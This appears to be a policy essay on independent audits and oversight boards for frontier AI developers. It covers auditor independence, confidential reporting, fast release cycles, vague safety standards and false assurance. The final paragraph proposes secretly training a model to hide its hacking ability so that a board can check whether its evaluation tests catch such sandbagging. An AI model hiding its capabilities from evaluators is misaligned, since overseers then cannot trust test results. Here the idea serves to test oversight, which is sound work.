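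Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under review, but let recent employees do narrow technical jobs for the audit team. This is a sensible compromise, much like the FDA's practice of letting people with ties to a sponsor give information to a monitoring board without joining it. Brundage and colleagues would also train university researchers as auditors. These measures will not produce many new auditors by the accord's deadline of 31 December, when six companies may be competing for the same few auditors.

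Developers also have secrets to protect. If a reviewer took away a copy of a model, thieves would have another place to steal it from, so reviewers should do their most sensitive work on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's directors, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. This arrangement would have helped with METR's November report on Anthropic, because a second set of experts could have examined the evidence that readers never saw.

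### Fast releases and unsettled standards

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may alter an AI system every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues say an audit could be out of date within days. They propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, holding extra reviews for new models and serious incidents, and using software to monitor everyday changes. A certificate would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held.

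Larkspur's board could approve a small update if an automatic rerun of its tests gave similar scores, and meet only for larger changes. Developers would still object that any delay helps their rivals. That objection is fair if only one company has a board, but much weaker if all the leading developers face the same delay.

Reviewers also have no generally accepted, detailed criteria for judging whether a model is safe enough. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that leaving such judgements to verifiers is an advantage, because detailed technical rules would soon be out of date.

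King is right that Congress should not write test scores into a statute. But a vague standard makes it easier for a developer to shop for a verifier that judges the benefits generously. Developers could at least publish their limits, as Larkspur might, so that outsiders could compare them and ask why one company tolerates three times as much risk as another.

Courts may also fill part of the gap. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. The court found the owner at fault even though few tugboats carried one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that sank. An AI developer might likewise be liable for leaving out a cheap safeguard, even if its competitors did the same.

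### The danger of false assurance

A weak oversight body could be worse than none if it persuades customers and legislators to stop worrying. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company did not consult the board before announcing plans for drones with Tasers in schools, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Until then, outsiders could reasonably have assumed that Axon would consult its board on such a contentious plan.

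Formal procedures can also help people ignore bad news. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind routine compliance. AI companies could fall into the same habit if passing the audit became the goal. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They also say the two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible. No auditor can therefore currently rule out serious deception by a developer, and customers who hear that a model has passed an independent audit are unlikely to know this.

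This is a good reason to distrust a body that has little access and cannot publish its objections. It is a weaker reason to distrust a body like Larkspur's, because without one the public would have only the company's word. Auditors can also limit the danger by stating how much they took on trust and what they could not examine. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

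Larkspur's board could also check whether its tests work. Engineers could train a model to hide its hacking ability and include it among the genuine models without telling the outside team. If the team passed it, the board would know not to rely on a low score.
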